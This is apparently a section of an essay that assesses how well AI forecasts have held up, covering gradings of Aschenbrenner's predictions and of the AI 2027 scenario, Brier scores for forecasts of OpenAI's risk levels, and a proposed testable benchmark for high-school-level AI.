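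Anthropic's model Claude did most of the analysis for a second grading, in March 2026. A person chose the questions and the framing, and Google's Gemini criticised the results in two rounds. Revenue was the clearest miss in this grading, because Aschenbrenner had predicted a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the most generous figure was $60 billion. Readers objected that the gap was less than a factor of two and that the deadline was still months away. The person running the grading agreed that the score was harsh and changed the wording. After another complaint, they added a section on China.

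The third grading, from July 2026, divided the essay into eight predictions. The grader marked three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The prediction marked wrong was that freely available models would fall far behind. Some readers thought this verdict was too severe, since the best models were still private, and the grader admitted that it depended on reading the claim broadly. The grader had also written down in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes later grades harder to skew.

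The three gradings are not all independent. The July grader used Claude for much of the research and drafting, and based the effective-compute verdict on the June 2025 review, including its mistake about the 15 months. In all three, investment has kept up with the forecast and revenue hasn't. None could settle whether AI will do the work of an AI researcher by the end of 2027, the claim that made the essay famous.

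### How far behind is AI 2027?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group included dozens of specific predictions so that it could check them later. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores each measurable prediction by the pace of real events relative to the story. If events take twelve months to get as far as the story did in six, the pace is 50%.

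Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the pace in the story. The story had AI taking over from human programmers and reaching superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, those events would come about 32 to 49 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029.

The figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 were about computation, which was mostly on pace, so the graders averaged within each category before combining the categories to keep computation from dominating the result. They said they cared more about what AI could do than about how much computation it had, which is a fair reason, though another grader could reasonably choose differently. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. At 84%, superintelligence would arrive in about mid-2028, almost a year earlier.

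Some individual grades are just as uncertain. Time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's forecasting model, but at only 66% of the pace on the group's published graph, because the graph contained an error. One of the graders explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that a low grade for how much AI speeds up AI research came mostly from the group's lower estimate of the speed-up at the start of the story. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was clearly wrong, since the group expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 and it reached 74.5%.

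In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, or about 75%. It had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the computation predictions for late 2025. Dropping the bad miss raises the average, but dropping the computation predictions, which were on pace, lowers it, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise from 65% was real. The group also wondered whether it should have chosen a different measure for its worst result, on how much the public worries about AI, which may well be true, though people rarely raise that doubt about measures on which they did well.

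Outside assessments of AI 2027 were more favorable. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) put events about one month behind the scenario roughly six months after its publication, or at about 83% of the predicted pace. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) counts 27 of 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track, and only four as behind. The other 22 were still emerging or impossible to test. Among the 31 with a clear verdict, the success rate is 87%.

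### Inputs, scores and levels

Forecasters have done best on spending and hardware. Companies order chips and sign electricity contracts years in advance, so much of the near future is already planned. Cotra was most wrong about algorithmic progress, which is also an input but can't be ordered in advance.

Benchmark scores have been harder to predict, and forecasts have mostly been too low. A score can stay near zero for years and then rise by 40 points in a single year, so someone who correctly predicts the rise can still get the year wrong. Revenue forecasts have missed in both directions. Revenue fell behind Aschenbrenner's forecast, but three leading AI companies reached $30.4 billion a year, against the 2025 survey's median forecast of $16 billion.

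Forecasts that AI will reach a named level, such as animal or student, have the poorest record, mainly because few have been specific enough to be proved wrong. Moravec's forecast of a lizard-like robot is one exception. He described what the robot would do, and it didn't arrive on time, although the computing power did.

OpenAI's risk levels are another exception. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of AI's danger in four areas, using the company's written definitions of "low", "medium" and "high". We can score the answers with the Brier score, which is

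(probability given − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Would OpenAI raise the risk level? | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Acting independently | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
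| Persuasion | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | none |

The average is 0.26, about what tossing a coin would score. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but these people had done well on benchmarks in the same survey. The missing score in the last row shows another difficulty, which is that the company that defined the levels could remove one before the forecast came due.

Even a precisely worded forecast can be disputed. In January 2026 a forecaster predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) explains that this seemed wrong by the summer, but that the case was more ambiguous on a closer look. Still, a journal's decision to accept or reject a paper is a definite event, and no similar event marks when AI reaches the level of a high school student.

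### A forecast about school level that could fail

Suppose someone predicted in 2024 that AI would reach PhD level by the end of 2025. The forecast came true if it is graded on GPQA, where GPT-5 Pro had beaten the experts by August 2025, but not if it is graded on the BabyVision puzzles, where most leading models weren't yet at the level of a three-year-old. The forecaster can accept the GPQA result and call the BabyVision one unfair, and nobody can show that this is wrong because no test was agreed on in advance.

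The same thing happened with Aschenbrenner's claim that models would overtake college graduates by 2025 or 2026. The July 2026 grader marked it as on track, citing scores of about 83% on a benchmark of office work and about 80% on a programming benchmark, as well as businesses' use of AI agents. Aschenbrenner hadn't specified which graduates or which work, so the grader had to choose. A grader who chose running a classroom or repairing a boiler would have reached the opposite verdict.

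A forecast about high school level that could be scored might read:

*By 31 December 2028, at least one AI system on public sale will do at least as well as the median American 17-year-old in each of ten categories of task.*

The forecaster would have to publish the ten categories now. They might include schoolwork, following a film, learning a new game, remembering last week's instructions, noticing that a friend is upset, and cooking a simple meal. For each category, researchers with no ties to AI companies would draw 200 secret tasks at random from 17-year-olds' daily lives. The AI systems and 1,000 randomly chosen pupils would attempt the tasks under the same time limits, with each pupil doing a small share. Where possible, the markers wouldn't know whose work they were judging. A system that had no way to attempt a task would fail it.

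A system's score has a margin of error of at most about seven points when a category has 200 tasks. With only 30, the margin could reach about 18 points, and a system could pass by luck.

Anyone who thinks cooking has nothing to do with intelligence could remove it, but only before seeing the results. Their prediction would then be narrower than "high school level", and readers could see by how much. A forecaster who gave the statement an 80% chance would get a Brier score of 0.04 if it came true and 0.64 if it didn't.

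To test the order of the levels as well, the researchers could write similar tests for ten-year-olds and for people with PhDs, and forecasters could predict when AI will pass each one. If a system passed the PhD test while still failing the one for ten-year-olds, the order would be wrong. If systems passed all three tests in order but years before or after the predicted dates, only the predicted pace would be wrong.
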